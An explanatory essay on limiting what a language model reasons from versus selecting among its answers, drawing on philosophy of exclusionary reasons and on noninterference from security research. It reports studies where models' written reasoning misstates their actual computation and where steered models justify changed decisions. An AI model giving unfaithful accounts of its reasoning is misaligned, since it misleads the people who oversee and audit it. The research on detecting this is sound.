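# Constraining how a machine-learning system reasons versus selecting among its answers, and whether judgment can be specified

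## Answers, written reasoning and inner computation

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by hand. The people who deploy it can govern it in two broad ways, by selecting among its outputs or by constraining its reasoning. Output selection means producing several candidate answers and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest or a filter accepts. A reasoning constraint limits how the system may reach an answer, whatever the answer is. Human institutions use both methods. For example, a manager who picks the best of ten job applicants is selecting among outputs, while a rule against considering applicants' age constrains the manager's reasoning.

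The distinction has become pressing for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them now write out some reasoning before they answer. Whether that text is the right thing to govern depends on how the model produces both the text and the answer.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-token string after which a model should assign the highest probability to "Berlin", a much lower one to "Bonn" and a still lower one to "Paris". The program running the model picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a page of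 output.

The same operation produces written reasoning, also called the chain of thought. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) describes a puzzle given to ChatGPT in February 2025. Five apples cost $15, and a shopper buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. When asked for the price of an orange without any reasoning, ChatGPT gave $5. When asked for an explanation, it wrote down the price of one apple ($3), the cost of six ($18), the total spent ($30) and the remainder for two oranges ($12), and reached the right price, $6. In results that Hanada reproduces, adding "Let's think about this logically" after arithmetic word problems raised accuracy from 17.7% to 74.5%.

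*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who evaluate these systems, gives the standard explanation of why writing helps. Each run of the model allows only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence, however hard the problem. But once the model has written an intermediate result, that result is part of the input to the next run. The model can therefore use the text as scratch paper and write more of it for a harder problem.

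Developers also train models to reason this way. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a first version, R1-Zero, a template telling it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The training reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and using the tags. DeepSeek trained the model "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", so it learned to write whatever reasoning tended to come before right answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

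A language model's written reasoning and answers both come from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. The model is a stack of layers. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and updates it at every layer. One part of a layer, called attention, moves information between positions, and another processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so anything a researcher adds to the vector at one layer carries forward to all the later ones. Someone with access to the model's internals can therefore edit activations as well as read them.

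### Output selection

Token choice is partly random, so running the same prompt several times gives different responses, and a system can choose among them. One simple method is a majority vote over the final answers, which raised R1-Zero's score on the same competition from 77.9% to 86.7%. Another is to keep only the responses that pass a check, such as matching a known solution or containing a program that runs correctly.

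The most common general method is best-of-N. As *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model generates N responses to a prompt *x*, and the system returns the response *a* with the highest score *s*(*x*, *a*). The score usually comes from a second model, either one trained to predict how good a response is or a language model acting as judge.

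Best-of-N changes how often each of the model's possible responses appears, but it adds no new ones. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the change depends only on where the response ranks by score. Let *F* be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no single response is very probable, selection multiplies the given response's chance of appearing by about N × *F*^(N−1). With eight candidates, a response at the 90th percentile becomes roughly 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median becomes a sixteenth as likely. How the model reached a response affects this change only through the score.

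Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a properly tuned version of best-of-N is optimal for win-rate, a measure based on comparing responses in pairs, under minimal conditions on the model and the scorer. Tuning matters because, as the pool of responses grows, an imperfect scorer is more likely to select one it overrates. When Schweisthal and colleagues ran three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score of the selected response kept rising as N grew, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

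### Three places to put a limit

A limit can apply to the answer, to the written reasoning, or to the inner computation that causes the answer. A limit on one does not necessarily carry over to the others, even though the three are causally connected.

A filter that checks only final answers can pass responses with flawed reasoning. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems up to eight times each, and a filter passed any response whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematics PhDs then re-marked 100 passed responses from each of three groups of problems, grouped by when the first pass came. They rejected 28% where it came on the first or second attempt, 35% where it came on the third or fourth, and 49% where it came between the fifth and the eighth. Some of those rejections may reflect defects in the reference answers,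 one of which Rao and colleagues found to be incomplete, but their examples also include responses that state the right number without deriving it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a correct answer reached by a flawed path a "false positive", and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes "Miracle Steps", where the solution jumps to the right result in a way that human annotators could not follow.

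Restricting what a model writes can also leave its internal computation unrestricted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimates the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation would satisfy a rule requiring the schoolbook method even though the computation broke it.

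The addition case is an imperfect test of written reasoning because Claude gave its explanation after the answer. In a closer case from the same research, Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number and sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no evidence of that calculation inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account of this work, which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers' method recovers only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

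How closely the text matches the computation also depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer to fairly easy questions from its activations near the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On harder questions, the text followed the computation more closely, and the model needed the text to make progress.

A limit on a model's entire inner computation would also constrain its written reasoning and its answer, because both come from that computation. The limits that researchers impose are much narrower. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a search function. They averaged the activations just before any reasoning text in cases where the model went on to call a tool, then subtracted the same average for cases where it did not. Subtracting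 a multiple of this difference from the model's activations should suppress tool calls. At the strongest setting, with the model writing out its reasoning, it stopped between 11% and 58% of them, depending on the model and the test set.

So *v* influences the choice (a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false decision changed nothing), but blocking it often did not change the answer. Either the model has other ways to reach the same decision or *v* captures only part of the tendency. Given the request "play baby Shark" and a volume control as the only available tool, the unedited model wrote that it could not play songs. With *v* added, the model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that when adding *v* changed the decision, the model often wrote a justification for the new one.

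### The loan example

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide loan applications. The model may consider an applicant's income and debts but not their religion, although the file reveals it. The bank accepts anyone whose debt payments take up less than 35% of their income. One applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $750 a month on existing debts.

In one run, the model divides 750 by 5,000, gets 15%, compares that with the limit and approves the loan. In a second run, it could pick up the applicant's religion, which its training data associate with reliable repayment, and approve the loan for that reason. Both runs reach the same decision about the same person, and the finances justify it both times. Only the line of reasoning differs. A line of reasoning is the route from considerations to a conclusion, whether the model writes it out or carries it out internally.

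Religion might even be informative here. If members of this faith really do repay more often, a model that uses the fact will predict better than one that ignores it, and the bank's rule forbids it all the same. Religion is then an excluded consideration: a fact that the decision-maker may not act on in a given decision, even if it would help predict the right answer. (The philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an "exclusionary reason".)

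Someone reviewing the approval could ask whether the reasoning is valid, whether it uses only permitted considerations, and whether the written version faithfully reports what produced the answer. A few variants of the case show that these are separate questions. In the table, validity concerns the written text, and permission concerns whatever produced the approval.

| What the model wrote | What produced the approval | Valid? | Permitted? | Faithful? |
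|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts take 15% of income, the limit is 35%, so approve | The same calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debts take 15% of income, the limit is 35%, so approve | The applicant's religion | Yes | No | No |
| People of this faith repay 97% of loans, 95% is enough, so approve | The same inference from religion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debts take 1.5% of income, the limit is 35%, so approve | The same faulty division | No | Yes | Yes |

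The second row is a problem for anyone who relies on reading the text, because its text is identical to the first row's. The reasoning in the third row is sound and candid, but it still breaks the bank's rule.

Validity and faithfulness both have workable definitions. Nwadike and colleagues call written reasoning valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They propose two scores. The step validity rate is the share of steps in each solution that pass a check, averaged over solutions. The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step passes. A ten-step solution with one step that fails contributes 0.9 to the first score's average and 0 to the second's.

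On this account, written reasoning is faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. To test this, an evaluator changes a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes as expected. The intervention faithfulness rate is the share of these changes that have the expected effect. In the loan case, the evaluator might change the written 15% to 50% and look for a refusal. If the model still approves the loan, it probably didn't rely on the figure. A refusal shows that the figure mattered, but religion may have mattered too.

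The guide does not address which facts a model may reason from, because its purpose is to establish whether models reason at all. The model in the third row could therefore score perfectly on all of the guide's measures, which is the bank's whole problem. More generally, can a designer limit the considerations that lead a model to its answers, instead of ranking the answers once they exist? If so, how should the designer state the limit, and what test or proof would show that it holds? Some decisions also call for judgment, the ability to tell which considerations and rules bear on a particular case and how they do so. Does any statement of the limit stop giving guidance when a decision requires this ability?

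## What makes a line of reasoning impermissible

A line of reasoning is permissible in a decision if the rules for that decision allow everything it relies on. Those rules may come from a law, an employer, a promise or the role of the person deciding. The same reasoning can therefore be permissible in one decision and not in another. The bank in the loan example forbids its model to use an applicant's religion when deciding whether to lend, but a clerk could properly use it to avoid booking a meeting on a religious holiday.

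Permissibility is different from validity, and also from reliability, which is how often reasoning of a given kind reaches true conclusions. In US criminal trials, for example, the exclusionary rule bars courts from using certain evidence that the police gathered by violating the defendant's rights. Suppose the police obtained a confession this way, and it contains details only the culprit could know. The inference from the confession to guilt may be sound, and inferences of that kind may nearly always be right, but a judge deciding the case must still disregard the confession. Adams points out in *In defense of exclusionary reasons* that the rule disqualifies the confession without supplying evidence of innocence or showing that the confession is unreliable. The legal system accepts some loss of accuracy in return for fairness to the defendant and a check on the state's power.

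Adams contrasts this with "undercutting", where something shows that a reason has no force in the circumstances. If part of a hamburger is rotten, its taste is no longer a reason to eat it. If the hamburger is fine but Kelly is a vegetarian, it is still tasty, and Kelly's companion may order it for that reason, but Kelly may not. In the loan case, a study finding that religion does not predict repayment would undercut the inference from religion. The bank's rule excludes that inference even if the study finds that religion does predict repayment.

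A line of reasoning can be permissible and still not be worth pursuing. From an income of $5,000 a month, the bank's model could calculate that the applicant earns $60,000 a year, about $164 a day, and nearly $7 an hour across all 24 hours. Each step is correct and breaks no rule, but none helps decide the application.

### Raz's exclusionary reasons

Joseph Raz set out the standard account of these limits in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). A first-order reason counts for or against an action, as rain counts in favour of carrying an umbrella. People ordinarily weigh their first-order reasons and do what the stronger set supports. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some other reason, and exclusionary reasons are the negative kind. According to Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, Raz held that an exclusionary reason always prevails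 over the first-order reasons it excludes, because it is of a higher order. Their relative strength does not matter. (The philosopher John Horty later gave exclusion a formal treatment in a logic of reasons.)

In an example from Raz, Colin promises his wife to make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, discusses his choice between a fee-paying school and a state school. If Colin pays the fees, he can't leave his job to write a book. His choice will also influence other parents, some of whom would struggle to afford the fees. Suppose the son's interests favour the fee-paying school, but all the reasons together favour the state school. On the usual reading of Raz, Colin should choose the fee-paying school. He should "act for the weaker rather than the stronger reason", because his promise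 excludes the stronger one.

In another example, Ann receives a complicated investment offer late at night and must decide by midnight, though she is tired and upset. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, so it shouldn't be weighed alongside the expected profit and the risk. Raz treats it instead as a reason for her not to act on her own assessment. Adams adds that the exclusion would no longer apply if Ann could rest before deciding, or if an alert partner could assess the offer for her.

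Raz's soldier, who has no such impairment, receives an order and believes, perhaps correctly, that the balance of reasons is against it. Perry explains that the soldier ordinarily treats the order as a reason not to act on that belief, rather than as one more consideration to weigh. If the soldier disobeys and turns out to have been right, the commanding officer will feel torn, because the action was right on the merits but wrong as disobedience. Raz takes this conflict as evidence that people use two distinct standards. An order also gives the soldier a positive reason to do what it requires. Raz called this combination a protected reason, which Heuer (2023) describes in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* as a first-order reason together with an exclusionary reason that shields it from competitors.

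Ann's case and the soldier's illustrate different reasons for limiting a machine. A developer might forbid a model to act on its own reading of medical scans because it reads them badly. The model's poor reading is like Ann's tiredness, and a better model would not need the limit. The bank's rule about religion is like the soldier's case, because it would apply however well the model reasoned.

### Acting on a reason and thinking about it

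*Requiem for a Concept* (Moore, 2023) distinguishes three senses of excluding a reason. In the motivational sense, a person must not be moved to act by the excluded reason. In the justificatory sense, the reason no longer bears on which action is right. In the heuristic sense, the person must not even think about the reason while deciding. Raz held to the motivational sense throughout his career. He called the heuristic reading "obviously wrong", since going through the excluded arguments for amusement or as an exercise does no harm if one doesn't act on them. The soldier may therefore conclude that the order is a mistake and remain blameless while carrying it out.

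Under Raz's version, the bank's model could write that the file reveals the applicant's religion and that it must not use this fact. A filter that rejected every response mentioning religion would reject that one, even if the model had obeyed the rule.

But Raz's permission to think about an excluded reason is harder to grant to a language model than to a soldier, because a model's later computation builds on what it has already processed. If the model processes the applicant's religion, that fact can affect the decision unless something prevents it. A designer can withhold the fact from the model, which is stricter than Raz requires, or let the model process it and then show that changing it would not change the decision. This second requirement is called noninterference.

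Adams rejects the motivational sense, partly because people do not choose their motives. Colin can choose a school, but he cannot simply decide which of his reasons will move him to choose it. Adams therefore prefers a justificatory account, on which Colin's promise changes the kind of choice he is making and so changes which facts count towards it. The objection about motives is weaker against a designer who controls which information can reach a decision, since the machine does not then have to choose its own motives. It still applies if the designer only tells the model not to be influenced by certain information.

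Kiesewetter disputes a different part of Raz's account, the claim that exclusion can make it right to go against the balance of reasons. Sometimes a person can do what the balance supports without acting for the excluded reason. In the loan example, both runs approve the same applicant, and the bank objects only to how the second run reached that answer. When this isn't possible, Kiesewetter argues, any exclusionary reason against acting on the decisive reason is defeated. If that is right, exclusion can require different reasoning but can't by itself justify a worse answer. A trial court that acquits because it has disregarded a confession would then need a further justification, such as the value of a fair trial. Adams would count that value as part of what the court is deciding.

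### Whether exclusion is only a very low weight

A sceptic could accept all of these examples and say that an excluded fact is one with very little weight. Suppose the bank approves an applicant when *f*, the strength of their finances relative to its cut-off, is above zero. If the bank also counts the evidence from religion, *r*, with a weight *w*, it approves when *f* + *w* × *r* is above zero. With *w* at 0.001, an applicant who falls one point short on finances would need more than 1,000 points of favourable religious evidence, while one who falls short by a hundredth of a point would need just over 10.

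Even with a low weight, religion can settle close cases, and any case once the evidence is strong enough. The bank's rule forbids both. Adams makes the same point about the hamburger. Making it tastier brings Kelly no closer to having a reason to eat it. Liking a student gives a teacher no reason to raise the student's grade, and liking the student twice as much would not justify even a small increase.

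The sceptic can answer by setting *w* to exactly zero, which in this formula gives the same decisions as exclusion, but for a different reason. If the bank fitted *w* to its repayment records, it would get zero only if religion added nothing to the prediction, and new records might change that. An exclusion holds regardless of how well religion predicts repayment. It also applies only to this decision, whereas a fact with no force would not matter in any decision.

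A better reply is that excluding a reason does differ from giving it a low weight, but that a reason can become too strong to stay excluded. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* argues that weightier reasons can defeat a legitimate directive, including reasons that the directive excludes. Suppose a soldier has orders to seize a village's trucks. The order may exclude the soldier's concern about the inconvenience to the villagers. But if the villagers would starve without the trucks, the same concern, now much stronger, seems to justify disobedience.

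This reply succeeds against the claim that a higher-order reason always wins, but it does not reduce exclusion to a low weight. Exclusion behaves more like a threshold, because concern for the villagers need not tip even a close decision unless it is strong enough to justify disobedience. Adams also allows exceptions, but explains them by what the commitment covers. Kelly's commitment to vegetarianism does not extend to starvation, so a starving Kelly may eat the hamburger and may even choose it for its taste. Taste alone could never lift the exclusion, however good the hamburger.

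The disagreement matters to anyone building a system with exceptions. If the excluded fact itself can become strong enough to count, the system has to assess its strength in every case, and the limit is only as reliable as that assessment. If other facts, such as a threat to life, lift the exclusion, the designer can list them in advance and the system does not have to weigh the excluded fact. But the list may omit a case that deserves an exception, and any rule for recognising such cases will need another rule to interpret it, and so on. The second arrangement is clearly better for the bank, because it should not start using religion even if religion predicted repayment perfectly.

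Perry separately objects that excluding one's own judgment is only one way to cope with uncertainty. Perry defines other second-order reasons that let people still weigh the first-order reasons, and argues that these describe how judges decide common-law cases better than exclusion does. For example, Ann might demand a much larger expected profit before trusting an assessment she made while tired, instead of disregarding it. But this does not help with the bank's rule, which is not a response to uncertainty about what religion predicts.

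Moore makes a broader objection about morality in general, arguing that laws and promises can outweigh a moral reason but cannot remove its force, because people have no such "sovereignty over morality". Adams considers a driver who sees an injured animal beside a highway where stopping is illegal. The danger of stopping might outweigh the animal's suffering, but it is hard to see how a traffic law could make the suffering irrelevant. Adams answers that morality leaves much for people to settle, such as which side of the road to drive on and some details of the legal definition of murder. Once a community has settled such a matter, the reasons for the other options no longer count. This answer is convincing for the side of the road but less so for the animal, whose suffering does not depend on any convention. A bank's lending rule avoids the difficulty because it can forbid the use of a fact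 without denying that the fact matters.

### Kowalski's separation of logic from control

The computer scientist Robert Kowalski drew a related distinction in "Algorithm = Logic + Control" (1979), which divides an algorithm into two components. The logic component contains the knowledge that the program may use to solve a problem. The control component determines how the program uses that knowledge, including which steps it tries and in what order. Kowalski argued that the logic determines what the algorithm means and that the control affects only its efficiency, so a programmer can often speed up a program without changing its logic.

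Suppose a program stores who is whose parent, along with the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find out whether Ana is Carl's grandparent, it can start with Ana's children and look for Carl among their children, or start with Carl's parents and look for Ana among their parents. If Ana has nine children, the second search will probably be shorter. Both searches use the same knowledge and, if run to the end, give the same answer.

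Kowalski was writing about how to program, but the separation also shows where a designer should put a limit on what a system considers. If the logic component contains no facts about religion and no rule for inferring it, no search strategy can use religion. An instruction in the control component to try religion last has a much weaker effect, similar to a low weight, because the program will still reach religion whenever the financial facts don't settle the matter.

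Training stores a language model's knowledge and its habits of using that knowledge in the same set of numbers, so there is no separate logic component from which a designer could delete a fact. Designers can therefore use Kowalski's division to describe clearly what they want, but it gives them a direct way to get it only in programs that list their facts and rules.

### Minsky's suppressors and censors

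Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, doubted that formal logic could be a good model of human thought. In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, Minsky (1980) recalls tutoring a student who understood the axioms of geometry but had been "sick the day the teacher explained how to find the proofs". Someone who knows only which steps are correct could derive billions of conclusions with no bearing on the problem. Minsky proposed that, to avoid repeating past mistakes in reasoning, people also learn many prohibitions on unproductive or harmful thoughts, and that jokes help to teach these prohibitions.

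Minsky's 1980 paper describes two ways to enforce a prohibition: stopping a bad thought after it arises ("Stop thinking that!") and preventing it from arising ("Don't even (or ever) think that!"). The paper calls both mechanisms censors and concentrates on the second. In the section *Suppressors* of his later book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky calls the first a "suppressor" and keeps "censor" for the second.

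A censor has to recognise the mental states that tend to come before the thought it blocks. Minsky gives it a short-term memory to capture what has just happened and a long-term memory to store what it learns. He places it in a "B-brain", which observes and acts on an "A-brain" in the way that the A-brain observes and acts on the world. The B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself, and disturb it, without understanding what the A-brain is thinking about.

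A suppressor wastes time because the mind must go back to find another idea after reaching the bad one. A censor can redirect thought while alternatives remain open, but it has to recognise many more states because a mind can reach the same bad idea by many routes. According to the section *Censors*, the memory required grows exponentially as the censor acts earlier, and "one also needs some positive plan" to solve a complex problem. Too many active censors can also prevent planning by rejecting every rough idea before the mind has developed it. Minsky offers all this as conjecture and reports no experiments.

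What the first mechanism blocks changed along with the names. In 1980 it suppresses the idea. In the book, a suppressor lets the idea occur but prevents the corresponding action, which is close to Raz's view that people may think about an excluded reason but not act on it. A censor enforces the stricter heuristic sense of exclusion, which Raz rejected. The book's suppressor still differs from Raz's exclusion because it blocks an action, whereas Raz excludes a reason for acting. A suppressor that blocked every loan for which religion appeared in the model's reasoning would turn away applicants whose finances were good enough. To comply with the bank's rule, the system would have to discard the reasoning about religion and decide the application again on the finances.

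For a language model, a suppressor could monitor the written reasoning for a forbidden argument and stop it. A censor would have to act earlier, perhaps on the activations. The tool-use experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that this sometimes works, and the failed edits may illustrate Minsky's worry about multiple routes.

### Four kinds of limit

Some limits on reasoning forbid a premise, while others forbid a source of information, a form of inference or a purpose.

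| Limit | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden premise | A public employer may not count an applicant's religion | Hiring the same person for their qualifications |
| Forbidden source | A court may not use a confession that the police obtained illegally | Proving the same facts with independent, lawful evidence |
| Forbidden form of inference | A person may not chain "is near" through many steps | Using it once or twice |
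| Forbidden purpose | A legislature may not use its taxing power in order to regulate | Passing the same tax to raise revenue |

The third example, from Minsky, is a child who reasons that ten is almost eleven, eleven is nearly twelve, and so on up to a hundred, and concludes that ten is almost a hundred. Every step looks acceptable, and so does the general principle that things near the same thing are near each other, so a checker that examined each step alone would miss the fault. Minsky's solution is to learn not to repeat the inference "more than a few times in any one argument", though he admits there is no elegant way to say how many times is too many.

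Checking whether a decision-maker obeyed a source limit requires a record of where they learned a fact, since the same fact may be usable when it comes from somewhere else. Even a complete list of the facts and steps may not show whether they obeyed a purpose limit, because two legislators could cite the same revenue forecast to support the same tax while only one of them wanted the revenue.

The tax example comes from Moore, who uses it to raise a problem that Raz seems never to have addressed: people often act for several reasons at once. As Moore reads the US Supreme Court's decisions on the federal taxing power, a tax is acceptable if Congress's "primary motive" was to raise revenue, even if some members also wanted to regulate. A bank could similarly forbid religion only as the main reason for a decision. It could instead require that religion make no difference to the outcome, or that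 religion play no part in producing it. Suppose an applicant's finances and religion would each have been enough for the model to approve the loan, and both contributed. The approval would pass the second standard, because the model would have approved the loan without the religious information, but it would fail the third, because religion contributed.

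## Why checking outputs one at a time cannot enforce a limit on reasons

A bank that wants to keep religion from affecting its lending cannot tell from one approved application whether it has succeeded. Given the same file, a system that would have rejected the applicant if their religion were different could produce the same written reasoning and decision as one that would have approved them whatever their religion. Computer security researchers have precisely described the same problem with private data, where one output rarely shows whether a program's public behaviour depends on that data.

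### Properties of runs and properties of systems

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system as the set of all the runs it could produce. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states the system passes through in one execution. For the bank's model, a run might record the applicant's file, the written reasoning and the decision.

A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all of its runs are in the set. For example, a policy may say that a program can't write to the network after reading from a file. A guard program can enforce this policy by watching each run separately and stopping any run that is about to break it. Filters on a model's answers also enforce trace properties. A filter that rejects approvals for applicants over the bank's debt limit needs to look at only one run at a time.

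A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems or, formally, a set of sets of runs. Checking whether a system satisfies one can require comparing its runs. Suppose a service must respond in under a second on average across all its runs. A run that averages five seconds may be acceptable because faster runs can make up for it, so nobody can judge that run without knowing about the others.

### Noninterference

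Noninterference is the requirement that changing a protected input makes no difference to a specified output. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for computers shared by people with different security clearances. It required that the actions of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance could observe.

Suppose a system always gives the same output for the same input, and let *f*(*x*, *s*) be its output for permitted facts *x* and protected fact *s*. In the loan case, *x* is the applicant's finances, *s* is their religion, and the output is the decision. Noninterference requires *f*(*x*, *s*) = *f*(*x*, *s*′) for all *x*, *s* and *s*′. If the system meets this requirement, religion makes no difference to the decision, but it could still play a part in producing the decision, which a stricter standard would forbid.

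No test that checks one run at a time is equivalent to noninterference. Suppose the bank gives its model discretion over applicants whose debts take between 35% and 40% of their income, so either decision is acceptable. Two applicants in this band have identical finances but different religions, A and B. Here are three systems that could handle them.

| System | Applicant of religion A | Applicant of religion B | Satisfies noninterference? |
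|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| 3 | Approve | Refuse | No |

A filter that accepts both System 1 and System 2 must pass all four of their runs. System 3 combines one run from System 1 with one from System 2, so the filter passes it too, although religion alone determines its decisions. A stricter filter that rejected every refusal in the band would exclude System 3, but it would also exclude System 2, which treats the applicants equally.

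### How selection can break the rule

Engineers often develop a program by starting with a loose specification and narrowing the behaviour it allows, a process called refinement. Narrowing never breaks a trace property, because if all the original runs were acceptable, the remaining ones are too. Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. In their example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines in advance which. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The system complies, since it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If the system is narrowed so that it always outputs the secret, every run is still one the original system allowed, but the system now violates the policy because its output reveals the secret.

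Output selection narrows a system in this way, because best-of-N only chooses among responses the model could already give. If the bank's model might approve or refuse any applicant in the discretionary band, a selector can pick approvals for applicants of religion A and refusals for applicants of religion B. Each decision is still on the bank's list of acceptable ones, so an auditor who reviews them one by one will find nothing wrong.

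A selector can do this without anyone intending it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Skywork, a model trained to score responses, scored the same response higher when the prompt described someone white or male. A uniform increase would not affect best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But the increase was larger for responses that the language model had written to the prompts describing someone white or male, so it could change which response is selected.

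Some hyperproperties do hold for every narrower version of a compliant system. Observational determinism, for example, requires a system to give the same output whenever the permitted inputs are the same. But every candidate for a given application would then contain the same decision, so selecting among them could not change it.

### A best-of-four example

A selector can also magnify a disparity without knowing anyone's religion. Suppose a model proposes approval with probability 0.6 for applicants of religion A and 0.5 for applicants of religion B, when their finances are identical and fall in the discretionary band. The system generates four independent candidate answers for each application.

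If the selector picks a refusal whenever there is one, it approves only when all four candidates are approvals, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.130 for A and 0.5⁴ = 0.063 for B. If it picks an approval whenever there is one, it refuses only when all four candidates are refusals, so it approves with probability 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974 for A and 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.938 for B.

| System | Approval probability, A | Approval probability, B | Approvals, A relative to B | Refusals, B relative to A |
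|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Four candidates, selector prefers refusal | 0.130 | 0.063 | 2.1 | 1.08 |
| Four candidates, selector prefers approval | 0.974 | 0.938 | 1.04 | 2.4 |

The selector that prefers refusal raises the approval ratio from 1.2 to about 2.1. The selector that prefers approval nearly equalises approval rates, but it makes applicants of religion B 2.4 times as likely to be refused, up from 1.25 times. Both selectors narrow the original gap of 10 percentage points, the first to 6.7 and the second to 3.7. Whether selection made the system fairer therefore depends on the measure, but religion still affects the outcome under both selectors.

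The effect on ratios grows with the number of candidates. With eight, the selector that prefers refusal approves applicants of religion A 4.3 times as often as those of religion B. This fits a general trade-off that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes, in which a larger pool produces higher scores but moves the output further from the model's own distribution. Demir and colleagues found a comparable pattern in training, where standard reinforcement learning improved a model's responses overall but increased the differences in quality between demographic groups.

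A system can also treat people differently even when one of its components treats them identically. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) consider a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser competing for one space on a web page. Suppose the job advertiser bids for each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5. The household-goods advertiser bids for the first person with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advert with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot establish whether the whole system is fair. A bank that tested its model but not its selector could miss a dependence on religion.

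### When selection is enough

Selection does guarantee independence when every application has exactly one correct decision, that decision depends only on permitted facts, and the filter accepts only that decision. Any system whose outputs all pass such a filter will give applicants with the same finances the same decision. The bank's 35% limit meets these conditions if the bank refuses everyone at or above it.

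If a filter would accept one decision for an applicant of religion A and a different one for an applicant of religion B with the same finances, a system could give those two decisions and pass. A filter that checks outputs one at a time therefore guarantees noninterference only if it allows just one answer for each set of permitted facts.

An accurate scorer doesn't meet these conditions by itself. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. But such a scorer can only choose a correct answer if one of the candidates is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.6 when the user belongs to one group and 0.5 when the user belongs to another. With four candidates and a perfect checker, the first group gets a correct answer 97.4% of the time and the second 93.8%.

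The system could instead keep generating candidates until one passes. Both groups would then always get the correct answer, but the first would need 1.7 attempts on average and the second 2. Someone who timed the responses might learn which group a user belongs to. Whether this matters depends on which outputs the designer wants to protect. Some versions of noninterference ignore a similar leak, in which a secret affects whether a program finishes.

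The conditions suit mathematics, where a correct answer can be hard to find but easy to check. They rarely suit hiring or discretionary lending, where several decisions may be acceptable. Where a simple rule such as the 35% limit decides the case, the bank could apply it directly and would not need a language model to propose answers.

### Comparing pairs of runs

A checker that compares two runs can catch some violations that a filter on single outputs misses. If a deterministic system gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in religion, those two runs prove that it violates noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule *k*-safety if any violation can be proved with at most *k* runs. Noninterference for deterministic systems is 2-safety, but other rules need more runs. If a system divides a secret into ten shares and must never output all ten across its runs, proving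 a violation could take ten runs.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a *k*-safety rule is equivalent to checking an ordinary trace property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. For the bank, an engineer would give two copies of the model the same finances but different religions, and treat any disagreement as an error in the combined run. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes HyperLTL, a logic for writing such rules. One HyperLTL formula requires that any two runs with matching permitted inputs always have matching outputs. When engineers have a complete finite model of a system, software can decide whether the formula holds.

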